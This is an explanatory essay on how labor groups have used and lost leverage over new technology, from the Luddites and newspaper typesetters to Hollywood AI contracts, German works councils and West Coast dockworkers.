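# Which groups keep leverage over AI deployment as human labor loses value

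## What a veto point is and where leverage comes from

Workers have often had some say over the machines that would do their work. Dockworkers, printers and doctors have at various times delayed a new technology, changed the terms on which it came in, or kept it out. They could do so mostly because somebody needed their work. A shipping company with a loaded vessel and nobody to unload it, for example, has a reason to negotiate. Artificial intelligence weakens that reason wherever it can do the work instead, which raises the question of what a group can still refuse when nobody needs its work.

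A group whose labor has lost its value cannot usefully refuse to work. It may still be able to refuse a signature, a building permit, a vote or a shipment of parts, and some of those refusals are very damaging to the other side. Its leverage also depends on whether it wants to limit deployment, the use of a system already built, or development, the training and building of such systems. A hospital's radiologists might keep a diagnostic program out of their department for ten years without affecting what its maker builds next.

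Leverage is the ability to win concessions because refusing to cooperate would hurt the other side. It also depends on how much the refuser would lose. The economist Suresh Naidu's *Varieties of Private Economic Power* describes power as the capacity to impose large losses on the other party to a transaction at little loss to oneself. Naidu has employers in mind, but the description applies equally well to workers who can shut down a factory for a month while living on strike pay.

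A veto point is a place in a process where one group's refusal stops or delays the whole process. Political scientists who study legislatures use the related term "veto player", which *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The veto players in the United States are the president, the House and the Senate under the constitution, and in much of Western Europe they are the parties in a governing coalition. A new policy can pass only if all the veto players prefer it to the existing one. Adding a player can shrink the set of such policies but never enlarge it, so countries with many veto players who want very different things tend to keep the policies they have. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) explains that an extra player sometimes changes nothing because the policy it wants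 is already among the possible compromises between the others.

Tsebelis mostly counts parliaments, presidents and parties as veto players. He allows that a powerful interest group can be one in its own policy area, and that unions and employers are veto players in corporatist countries, where they settle wages together with the government. Ganghof's warning applies with some force to such cases. It is hard to tell an actor whose agreement is necessary from one who is merely influential, and a scholar who is flexible enough about who counts can construct a veto explanation for almost any outcome. A union that managers consult about a new machine holds a veto only if they cannot introduce the machine without its agreement.

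A strike also differs from a senate's veto because it stops the existing arrangement. When a senate refuses a bill, the old law stays in force and the senators lose nothing by waiting. During a strike, the employer loses output and the workers lose wages, so the outcome depends on who can bear the losses longer.

### Sources of leverage

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from organizing, mainly through unions and political parties but also through works councils, seats on company boards and sometimes community organizations. Structural power comes "simply from the location of workers within the economic system," so a crane driver has it even without joining an organization.

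Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Marketplace power comes from scarcity. Workers have it when they possess rare skills that employers want, when unemployment is low, or when they can live on something other than wages. Workplace bargaining power belongs to people inside a tightly connected process, where a small stoppage at the right spot disrupts work far beyond the people who stopped. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone had earlier called much the same thing positional power.

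Workers can lose the leverage that comes from scarcity while gaining leverage from their position in production, as they did when the assembly line spread. The line broke skilled trades into simple tasks, so employers could hire people with little or no industrial experience, and workers' marketplace power fell. Their associational power also fell, since the existing craft unions could not easily absorb the newcomers. Many observers in the early twentieth century were sure that labor movements were finished. But a few activists at one station could now halt an entire plant, and a strike at a plant making a key part could halt a whole corporation. American car workers and others used this leverage from the 1930s. The precedent is some evidence against predictions that a new technology must end workers' power, but it is limited because the leverage depended on the line still needing a person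 at each station.

The person also does not need to be an employee. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) describes "logistical power," the ability to slow the movement of goods and people along a route, and gives the example of Uganda's self-employed minibus and motorcycle taxi drivers.

Researchers have tried to measure positional power directly. Perrone used Italian input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how widely a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. According to New Politics' review of *Labor Power and Strategy*, a later book on the subject, workers in the more disruptive industries earned somewhat more but were hardly more inclined to strike. The reviewer suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough. If so, strike counts understate this kind of power, perhaps badly. A conference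 paper, *Structural Leverage at Work* (2026), applies the same idea to occupations in the United States. Occupations make more sense than industries here because a port's crane operators and marketing staff belong to the same industry but have very different power to stop the port.

Wages are therefore a poor guide to leverage, because pay roughly reflects what it costs to hire and keep someone, while leverage depends on how much disruption that person's refusal would cause, and for how long. If a modestly paid guard who checks credentials at the only gate of a container terminal walks away, and nobody else may open the gate, trucks queue outside and ships wait. An analyst who earns ten times as much writing a weekly report on freight prices for the terminal's managers could stop for a month, and the terminal would unload ships as before.

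Law is another source of leverage, and it doesn't depend on scarcity or a place on the production line. A license reserves an activity for approved people. Where the law requires a doctor's signature on a prescription, a hospital still needs the doctor even if it has a program that could prescribe well. Schmalz and colleagues use the broader term "institutional power" for legally fixed rights, such as the right to bargain collectively, and point out that labor can fall back on these rights even when its other sources of power weaken. The law can also give leverage to people who never did the work, such as a town council that can hold up a building project because it must approve the site.

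Law also supports the other kinds of power. As Silver notes, associational power has historically depended on state rules that guarantee the right to form a union and require employers to bargain with it. A legislature that repeals those rules weakens workers even if their jobs have not changed.

### The most an employer will concede

A simple model puts these sources together. Suppose a group stops work and the employer loses L dollars a day. The employer can wait until the group gives in. If that takes H days, the group's holdout time, waiting costs L × H. Or the employer can find a substitute, human or machine. That takes T days, the replacement time, and costs L × T in lost business plus C, the extra cost of running with the substitute over the period that a settlement would cover. C includes training and equipment, minus any saving on pay, so it can be negative. An employer who cares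 only about money will concede at most the cheaper of the two:

ceiling = min(L × H, L × T + C)

The result is an upper limit on the total value of the concessions. How far below that limit a settlement falls depends on the bargaining. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | L per day | H | T | C | Cost of waiting | Cost of replacing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to replace | $50 million | 40 days | 90 days | $200 million | $2 billion | $4.7 billion | $2 billion |
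| Quick to replace | $50 million | 40 days | 5 days | $200 million | $2 billion | $450 million | $450 million |
| Quick to replace, and the substitute is cheaper | $50 million | 40 days | 5 days | −$300 million | $2 billion | −$50 million | −$50 million |

Dividing C by L converts the extra cost into days of losses. In the slow case, $200 million equals four days of losses, so replacing the group costs as much as a 94-day stoppage. The group can last only 40 days, so the employer would rather wait. If a bigger strike fund let the group hold out for 80 days, the ceiling would double to $4 billion. In the quick case, replacement costs as much as a nine-day stoppage, so extending the strike fund past the ninth day doesn't raise the ceiling.

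When the substitute is also cheaper by $300 million, the employer comes out $50 million ahead by replacing the group, even after five days of losses. It will therefore replace the group even if the group asks for nothing. The group can change that only by giving up more than $50 million of its own pay or conditions.

Positional power raises L, scarcity raises T and C, and organization raises H, mostly through strike pay and discipline. AI that can do the work lowers both T and C, but where the work requires a license, T lasts as long as it takes to change the law. Pay affects only C, and higher pay reduces a group's leverage because replacing an expensive group saves the employer more. T counts only the days of lost output, so an employer who installs the machine or trains substitutes while the group is still working can begin the dispute with T close to zero.

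The formula omits a good deal, including strike law. Security staff at Barcelona's airport are on strike until 7 January 2027 under a 90 percent minimum-service requirement, according to Airlate's *Barcelona airport security strike December 2026* (2026). If a rule like that cut the daily loss in the slow case by nine-tenths, to $5 million, the ceiling would drop from $2 billion to $200 million, even with the same workers in the same positions.

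An employer may concede more than the ceiling if customers or ministers take the strikers' side. Schmalz and colleagues call this public sympathy part of societal power, which comes from alliances with other groups and from winning public arguments. Solidarity from other workers can also multiply L. When about 250 port watchmen in Southern California threatened to strike in November 2026, thousands of other port workers looked set to honor their picket lines (Schuler 2026, *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach*).

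A group also gains little from potential leverage if its members are unwilling to use it. Union members may pay their dues and still decline to strike, and Silver cautions that the power workers have doesn't necessarily match how much of it they use.

### Ways past a veto

The simplest way to overcome a refusal is to wait until the people refusing run out of savings or morale. This works only if refusing hurts them. Strikers lose wages every day, but a licensing board or town council can withhold approval for years with almost no harm to its members. This gives such bodies an advantage that a much larger union may lack.

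When other people or a machine replace the holders of a position, the position remains and may keep its leverage. That leverage then passes to the new holders or to whoever maintains and supplies the machine.

In a buy-out, workers accept the machine in return for pay, pensions or job guarantees. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) sets aside cases in which a player receives specific payoffs for agreeing. Ganghof explains that the theory needs this restriction because even a large number of players may easily agree on a change if they can pay one another. Such payments are ordinary in labor disputes, and employers can benefit from them. Wright argues that workers whose union has secured their jobs are more willing to accept new technology, one of several reasons why he thinks a strong labor movement can serve employers better than a middling one. But once the machine is running, the employer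 can do without the workers much sooner, so a group can generally trade away this particular refusal only once.

Bypass means moving the work, the place or the customer beyond the veto holder's reach. A familiar example is moving a factory abroad, and writers Silver surveys point out that the threat to move can be enough. Silver doubts that moving works permanently. Companies that moved production to Spain, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea in search of cheap labor weakened the workers they left behind, but the new workers also held strategic positions and went on to build powerful labor movements. Those movements depended on the new factories needing workers too.

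The last way is to change the rule that creates the veto: repeal the license, restrict the strike, or take the decision away from the town. The result depends heavily on who controls the procedure. Tsebelis observes that a president who can call a referendum may use it to override every other veto player, whereas a referendum that citizens can start themselves is an additional constraint on all of them. Repealing a legal veto is itself a change of policy, so it has to get past the country's other veto players. By his theory, other things being equal, an existing legal protection is safer in the United States or Italy, which have many veto players, than in the United Kingdom or Greece, where Tsebelis counts one. For the same reason, a group that has no protection yet will find it harder to get one enacted in the United States or Italy.

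## Unions that bargained over machines, from weavers to screenwriters

The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, when they had almost no other way to put pressure on an employer. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made unions illegal, so workers could not openly raise a strike fund or sign an agreement. In the Nottingham hosiery trade, Luddites smashed the stocking frames of employers who used them to make cheap, badly finished stockings or who hired untrained workers below the customary rate. They had little objection to the frame itself, which was two centuries old. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot," and some hosiers did raise their rates.

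Yorkshire's croppers finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, a job that machines could do without them, whereas hosiers still needed knitters to work the frames. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops to the textile districts, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to nearly 1,500 in 1817, when about a third of the croppers had no work.

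Farm workers were even less organized. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, they burned barns, attacked officials and wrecked threshing machines. Threshing by hand provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. For each of 9,674 parishes, they counted the threshing machines mentioned in advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and in official farm surveys, then matched the counts to records of unrest. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more.

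The comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew poorly in Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Those parishes otherwise resembled their neighbors, including in how much unrest they had seen before 1830. They estimate that each extra recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish.

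That figure looks too large, probably because the records miss most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had ever advertised one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, still more than double the average.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near a manufacturing town, where a laborer could look for other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because it comes from a simpler comparison. It fits the idea that people resist a machine most when they cannot find other work.

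The army put the riots down and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The rioters may still have got some of what they wanted. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale. Many farmers had never been keen on the machines, partly because they paid poor rates to support the parish's unemployed laborers. The machines therefore saved farmers as a group little money, and a modest threat was enough to deter them.

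### Two newspaper disputes

Newspaper printers in the twentieth century had legal unions, strike funds and a strong bargaining position. Newspapers can't be sold a day late, so a stoppage in the composing room, where printers turned copy into metal type, cost the publisher a full day's income. New York's printers used this leverage in a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963 that shut down the city's main papers. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, held the sole right to set type and even had its members reset advertisements that arrived ready to print. This leverage could also hurt the printers. By 1967, four of the city's seven big dailies had closed, for several reasons, and the printers lost those jobs.

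By the early 1970s a typist could enter a story at a terminal and a computer could set it. Publishers in other cities had already brought out papers during printers' strikes by putting managers and office staff at keyboards. In 1974 Bertram Powers, who led Local 6, gave up the union's veto over automation while it was still worth something to publishers. He let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate their composing rooms as they liked, and in return they guaranteed jobs until retirement to about 1,800 printers. The *Times* set its last page in hot metal in July 1978 and retrained its printers to paste up what the computers produced. The publishers did not replace printers who retired. The national union, which had existed since 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America (CWA) at the end of 1986.

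Printers at *The Times* of London fought twice over the same technology. In December 1978 the owner, the Thomson Organisation, shut the paper for almost a year to make them accept it. But Thomson had no other way to produce the paper, and when *The Times* returned, the printers still controlled the keyboards. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already owned the *Sun* and the *News of the World*, bought it in 1981. The company then equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London, telling the unions it was for a planned evening paper, and quietly staffed and tested it with the help of the electricians' union.

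With Wapping ready, News International demanded a no-strike agreement and an end to the rule that only union members could hold the jobs. The print unions struck on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed about 5,500 strikers and moved its four papers to Wapping, where journalists typed their stories straight into the system. The papers kept coming out, and the unions gave up in February 1987 after a year of picketing. The strikers received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

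In the earlier model's terms, News International had cut the replacement time to about a weekend by arranging replacements in advance. New York's publishers could probably have set type without printers in 1974, but they would have had to get pressmen, drivers and reporters to cross a picket line every night for as long as the dispute lasted. Their contract also still reserved typesetting for the union. Guaranteeing jobs to an aging workforce was a cheap way to remove both problems.

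The law hurt the London printers more. American law let employers hire permanent replacements for strikers, but British employers could dismiss an entire striking workforce without redundancy pay. The company's solicitors had advised, in a letter that later leaked, that this would be the cheapest way to dismiss the printers. Recent legislation had also made most sympathy action unlawful. When the print union SOGAT told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the Murdoch papers, a court fined it and seized its assets of about £17 million.

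Solidarity among workers also failed. Electricians ran the plant, and most journalists went to work there. The haulage firm TNT carried the papers by road, so the company didn't need railway workers, who might have refused to carry them.

Neither union kept the machine out. The New York printers won good terms because they agreed to it before the publishers had a complete substitute for their labor, but the terms benefited only people already on the payroll, not a teenager who might have become a typesetter in 1980.

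### What AI clauses forbid, and what they only delay

The Communications Workers of America, which absorbed the typographers' union, now includes the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, and a union of video game testers. Both have bargained over AI, but the most detailed terms are in Hollywood contracts.

Hollywood's writers won their first AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike, according to Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations. Under those rules, a studio cannot treat AI output as a writer's work when it decides pay and credit, and cannot require a writer to use AI. It must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

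Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved the successor contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 rules and adds one about training. Under the memorandum of agreement published by WGA, a company that sells a license to train an AI system on writers' work must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss it, "including remuneration, if any." The rule doesn't let the union refuse the license or entitle it to a fee. It applies only when the buyer is an unaffiliated company and the system is public-facing and commercially available, so a studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would apparently owe no notice. However, the companies must also meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI.

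The union also needed its leverage for other issues. Its health fund was in trouble, which the WGA attributes partly to a shrinking industry that left fewer writers with jobs. The companies agreed to put in $280 million of new money. Scarcer work weakens writers' bargaining power, so it isn't surprising that they won only a right to be told.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has gone further, because an actor's face and voice are hard to separate from the actor. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that under the union's 2023 contract, an employer who makes a digital replica of a performer needs the performer's consent to use it and, in most cases, must pay again. But when asked whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, SAG-AFTRA answers that "the short answer is yes." This leaves a large gap in the consent right, since a background actor probably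 can't decline and still get the part, though a star can.

The 2026 contract, which runs to June 2030, closes several smaller gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms that members went on to approve:

- Producers must get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027.
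- A producer who uses a replica that someone else made must pay at least the day performer's rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them.
- A producer who transfers a replica to another owner stays responsible for how that owner uses it, unless the union approves the transfer.
- During a strike, producers may not use a performer's replica wherever the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work.

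The strike rule matters most for leverage because without it, a studio could replace strikers almost immediately with their own likenesses.

Synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without copying any identifiable person, are a harder problem for actors because there is nobody whose consent a producer needs. The union was expected to ask producers who use them to pay what a human would have earned into a fund. The trade press called this the "Tilly Tax," after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites studio sources who said the studios would not consider it, because they had not yet used such performers and disliked writing rules for something hypothetical.

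The studios agreed instead to notify the union and bargain, and said they did not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value." They must show this value even compared with a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages beyond what a human would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value." Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month and argues that the uncertainty will deter producers. That may hold while synthetic actors are a novelty, but a studio that expected to save millions on a production could probably accept a month's delay and the risk of damages.

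TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that members ratified the new contract with 91.42 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent. The 2023 contract passed with 78.33 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Update*. Some members thought the new contract gave away too much. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, told the Miami Herald that it "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers."

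The actors' separate contract for commercials sets the clearest price for using a replica. According to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), an advertiser who uses a replica where the performer would otherwise have appeared in person must pay at least 1.5 times the standard session fee, plus the usual fees for running the commercial. A replica therefore costs more in fees than the performer would, and is worth using only if it saves enough on travel, crew and studio time.

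Outside Hollywood, union AI provisions are usually notice clauses. Between 85 and 90 NewsGuild contracts have explicit AI provisions, the union's president told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The contract at Politico, a political news company, has been tested in arbitration. It requires human oversight, as well as 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management brings in AI tools that materially affect members' jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. In 2024 Politico introduced two tools without following those steps. One posted live summaries of events on the homepage, and the other generated 500-word reports for subscribers. The union filed grievances that August, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled in its favor. According to the union's account in Press Gazette, the arbitrator found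 that both tools had produced errors that no editor checked. NewsGuild announced that Politico then agreed to shut both down.

Politico's contract never gave the union a right to refuse the tools, though Axios describes them as introduced without the union's permission. Politico lost because it skipped the required procedure, and it could presumably introduce a better tool after 60 days and good-faith bargaining. Even so, the ruling took 15 months, and it gives managers at other newspapers a reason to check their contracts before introducing AI tools.

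In 2023, ZeniMax, a game company owned by Microsoft, made an AI agreement with a union of 376 members, mostly quality assurance testers. The agreement has six guiding principles, according to CODE-CWA's announcement. CWA says the company must give notice when AI may affect members' work and must bargain over those effects if the union asks. This is weaker than a right to bargain over whether to adopt a tool. Members ratified the full contract after more than two years of talks, and it also includes wage increases and job security measures, according to CWA.

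| Agreement | Forbids a use | Requires consent | Requires notice or bargaining | Sets a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 rules | Treating AI output as a writer's work; requiring writers to use AI | No | Disclosure of AI material | No |
| Writers, 2026 training licenses | No | No | Notice and a meeting | No |
| Actors, replicas | During strikes, in most cases | Yes, but refusing can cost the job | Business reason for a scan | Day rate or more for replicas made elsewhere |
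| Actors, synthetic performers | No, but producers state they will limit use | No | Notice, bargaining, arbitration | Only as possible damages |
| Actors, commercials | No | Yes | No | 1.5 times the session fee |
| Politico | AI output without human oversight | No | 60 days' notice and bargaining | No |
| ZeniMax | No | No | Notice, and bargaining over effects | No |

News International won at Wapping because it could prepare a substitute in secret, and a clause that requires 60 days' notice takes away part of that advantage. The union gains time to organize, find allies or strike a deal like the one in New York. But the union gains nothing lasting if its members have no leverage left when the 60 days are up.

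### Rights that come from statute

A contract clause lasts until the next negotiation, but in Germany the law gives workers a say over new technology through works councils. Employees elect these councils to represent everyone in a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees may elect one, though most small firms have none.

The council's rights depend on the type of decision. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer may not introduce technical equipment that monitors employees' behavior or performance unless the council agrees. German courts apply this to any equipment capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Since almost all workplace software records who did what and when, the rule lets councils hold up a great deal of AI. If the two sides cannot agree, either can call a conciliation committee, which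 has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and whose decision binds both. An employer who goes ahead without the council's agreement or a committee decision risks a court order to stop.

The council has much less power over job losses. It can demand information and consultation, and since 2021 it has been entitled to an outside expert when it assesses an AI system. When an employer plans major cuts, the council can force it to accept a social plan that provides severance pay and similar compensation, but it cannot block the cuts or call a strike. It can therefore delay a system, change its design and make the employer compensate workers who lose their jobs.

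Employers can sometimes get around the monitoring rule. In January 2024 a Hamburg court decided that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts without the works council's agreement, because the employer couldn't see the data and so couldn't use it to monitor anyone.

Other European workers have weaker versions of these rights. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites the articles on information, consultation and collective bargaining in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as grounds to ask whether a company's use of AI "remains a unilateral managerial decision." But the Charter binds governments when they apply EU law and rarely gives an employee a claim against a private employer.

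Like other legal rights, the council's veto doesn't depend on labor being scarce. But employees have to elect the council, and a company that starts out with AI and four staff will never have one.

### Whether unions slow machines down

Historians remember dramatic disputes, so statistical studies are a useful check on their accounts. Few of these studies measure AI, and the studies differ in how they measure unions.

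The strongest evidence that unions slow technology comes from research and development. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared American firms where a union narrowly won a workplace election with firms where it narrowly lost, so which firms unionized was close to random. Three years later, the firms with a new union had 8.7 percent fewer patents, and the quality of their patents was 12.5 percent lower. The study measured invention, though, and a firm that files fewer patents can still buy robots from other companies.

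Studies differ on whether workplaces with employee representation use more or less technology. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with works councils generally had less digital technology. Where many employees did physically demanding jobs, however, workplaces with councils had more. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation made more use of advanced technologies, including robots. These are mostly correlations, and large, modern plants are more likely to have both robots and a council.

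German company boards provide a cleaner test. Until 1994, Germany required every stock corporation to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. It then dropped the rule for new corporations but kept it for most older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms founded just before and just after the change. Worker seats had no effect on wages and, if anything, raised capital investment. This weakens the claim that workers with a vote will keep a company from investing in new machines.

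Discussions of which workers robots harm usually compare the United States and Germany. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. In Germany, as Marciniak notes, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but local employment held up because services grew. Workers already in a factory were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new task, and the losses fell mainly on young people who never got hired.

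That is close to the New York printers' bargain on a national scale. Strong unions and works councils are a plausible reason, but Germany also differs from the United States in its training system and export industries, so the study's evidence does not establish that unions were the cause.

Virginia Doellgast, a labor relations scholar at Cornell, told AFP in *US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025) that workers usually don't want to stop technology: "They just want to have some control." Judging by the contracts, some control is roughly the most that unions have won, except for the dockworkers, who secured a moratorium on full automation of certain port operations.

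### Institutions or technology

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group with close ties to unions, think the debate overrates machines. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they argue that American workers lost ground after 1979 because governments let unions decline, let the minimum wage erode and tolerated high unemployment. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet arrived and productivity growth jumped, yet wages rose at a healthy rate for most workers because unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for them. On this view, a law aimed at AI doesn't fix workers' lack of bargaining power. For example, banning the software that employers used in the mid-2010s to reject applicants who had been out of work for six months would only have changed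 which unemployed person got the job.

Other economists put far more weight on automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among groups whose routine tasks were automated. Bivens and Zipperer object that much research of this kind assumes competitive labor markets, in which neither employers nor workers have power over pay, and then infers the effect of technology from changes in wages. If employers do have such power, the same wage data could reflect weaker unions.

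The newspaper disputes suggest that both camps are partly right. Much the same typesetting technology led to guaranteed jobs in New York and mass dismissal in London, largely because of differences in law, timing and the actions of other unions, as Bivens and Zipperer would expect. But no institution in either city kept publishers dependent on typesetters. The anti-union laws did so much damage at Wapping because the company already had a working substitute. Seven years earlier, when *The Times* had been unable to print for most of a year, its printers had won.

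The late 1990s are also a weaker guide than they look, because low unemployment helped workers then only because growing firms still needed people for the work that the internet created. Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI could turn out differently. In a webinar that EPI (2026) summarizes, they rated their alarm as "pretty low" but said that if they were wrong, the gains would go to whoever owned the AI, and its ownership would have to be redistributed. Legislatures would have to do that, since a union bargaining with one employer hardly could.

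*Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), from the TUC, the federation of British unions, argues that companies are struggling to profit from AI and need their employees' knowledge of the work to do so. Its example is Ford, which rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. The argument is sound, but the leverage it describes is temporary. Once employees have shown a company how to reorganize a job around AI, the company needs their knowledge much less, so unions should ask for a guarantee before the reorganization, as Powers did.

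Unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025, about 16.5 million people, according to Economic Policy Institute figures cited by Axios. The share is about 36 percent in education, training and library jobs, 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Programmers and financial analysts do much of the work that AI systems already do well, but very few of them have a union contract that could include a clause on AI. Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that high pay and perks had given such workers an "illusion of protection."

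## Dockworkers, air traffic controllers and other workers at choke points

The dockworkers who won that moratorium had leverage that few programmers or journalists have. Most manufactured goods that cross an ocean pass through a few large container terminals, and the workers there can close them in a day. Workers at such choke points have won a lot over the past 150 years, but they have also lost badly, sometimes even when no machine took over their jobs.

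### Coal, oil and the number of routes

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that the way coal moved helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote, legal unions and social insurance. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries drew most of their energy from a few coalfields, and the coal traveled along a few railways, canals and docks to the places that burned it. Miners worked underground in small groups with little supervision and were used to making their own decisions. Railwaymen could stop the coal at a junction. Together, miners and railwaymen could cut off much of a country's energy, and governments made large concessions to avoid that.

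In Mitchell's account, switching from coal to oil removed the choke point. Oil needs fewer workers for the same energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. Tankers need few dockers, and their owners can redirect them mid-voyage if the port ahead is on strike. He compares the oil network to an electricity grid, in which energy can flow around a break, whereas coal had to pass along a single trunk line. He also argues that American officials who used Marshall Plan money to move Western Europe from coal to oil did so partly to weaken the miners' unions.

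Kaveh Ehsani and other scholars of oil labor object that accounts like Mitchell's leave out oil workers. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut the country's output from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, and the Shah fled the following January. Mitchell does describe earlier oil strikes in Baku and the Middle East. Several of them failed because governments sent troops, which has little to do with the physical properties of oil.

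Working in coal didn't guarantee victory either. British miners, railwaymen and transport workers formed an alliance in 1914 to strike together, but in April 1921 the other two groups refused to strike with the miners. The 1926 general strike in support of the miners lasted nine days. The miners stayed out for months afterward while Britain burned imported coal, then went back on worse terms. They needed the railwaymen and dockers to use their leverage.

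These objections weaken Mitchell's point about the number of workers more than his point about routes. Even a large workforce can't stop a system if the goods can go another way.

### The West Coast bargain of 1960

Before containers, gangs of longshoremen moved cargo piece by piece. On the American West Coast they belonged to the union now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges. Its rules limited most sling loads to 2,100 pounds, fixed the size of gangs and sometimes required men to unload a pallet onto the dock and reload it. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union saw trucks and railways taking the coastal trade and feared that the government might impose worse terms if it resisted change. In 1957 it decided informally to let employers pay to end the rules.

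The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set the price. The association, which represents the employers, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, or $29 million in all. In return the employers gained the right to change working methods and use labor-saving machinery. Specifically, the union gave up:

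- the sling limit, except where the work was still done as it had been when the limit was agreed
- any requirement to handle cargo more than once
- the customary gang of eight men in a ship's hold, which fell to a minimum of four, with extra men for cargo that they had to move by hand

The union also promised that its members would keep working during disputes, except those over genuine safety issues. Employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement. They could not speed up the work to an onerous pace or give the dock work to anyone but longshoremen.

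The fund was for "fully registered" men, so it did nothing for newer workers who filled in when the docks were busy. It would top up a registered man's weekly pay if new methods cut his hours, but not if a fall in trade did. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

The employers' own figures, which Keesling reproduces, show that the men had little need of that guarantee at first:

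| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Cargo (millions of tons) | Tons per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 19.9 | 0.84 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 31.2 | 1.17 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 39.5 | 2.01 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 4.70 |

Trade grew so quickly in the early 1960s that dockworkers' hours rose. By 1966 the fund held $13 million, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, and the union voted to pay out most of it as $1,200 bonuses. The next contract dropped the pay guarantee and offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 after 25 years' service. The guarantee ended at a bad time, because containers were about to halve the hours.

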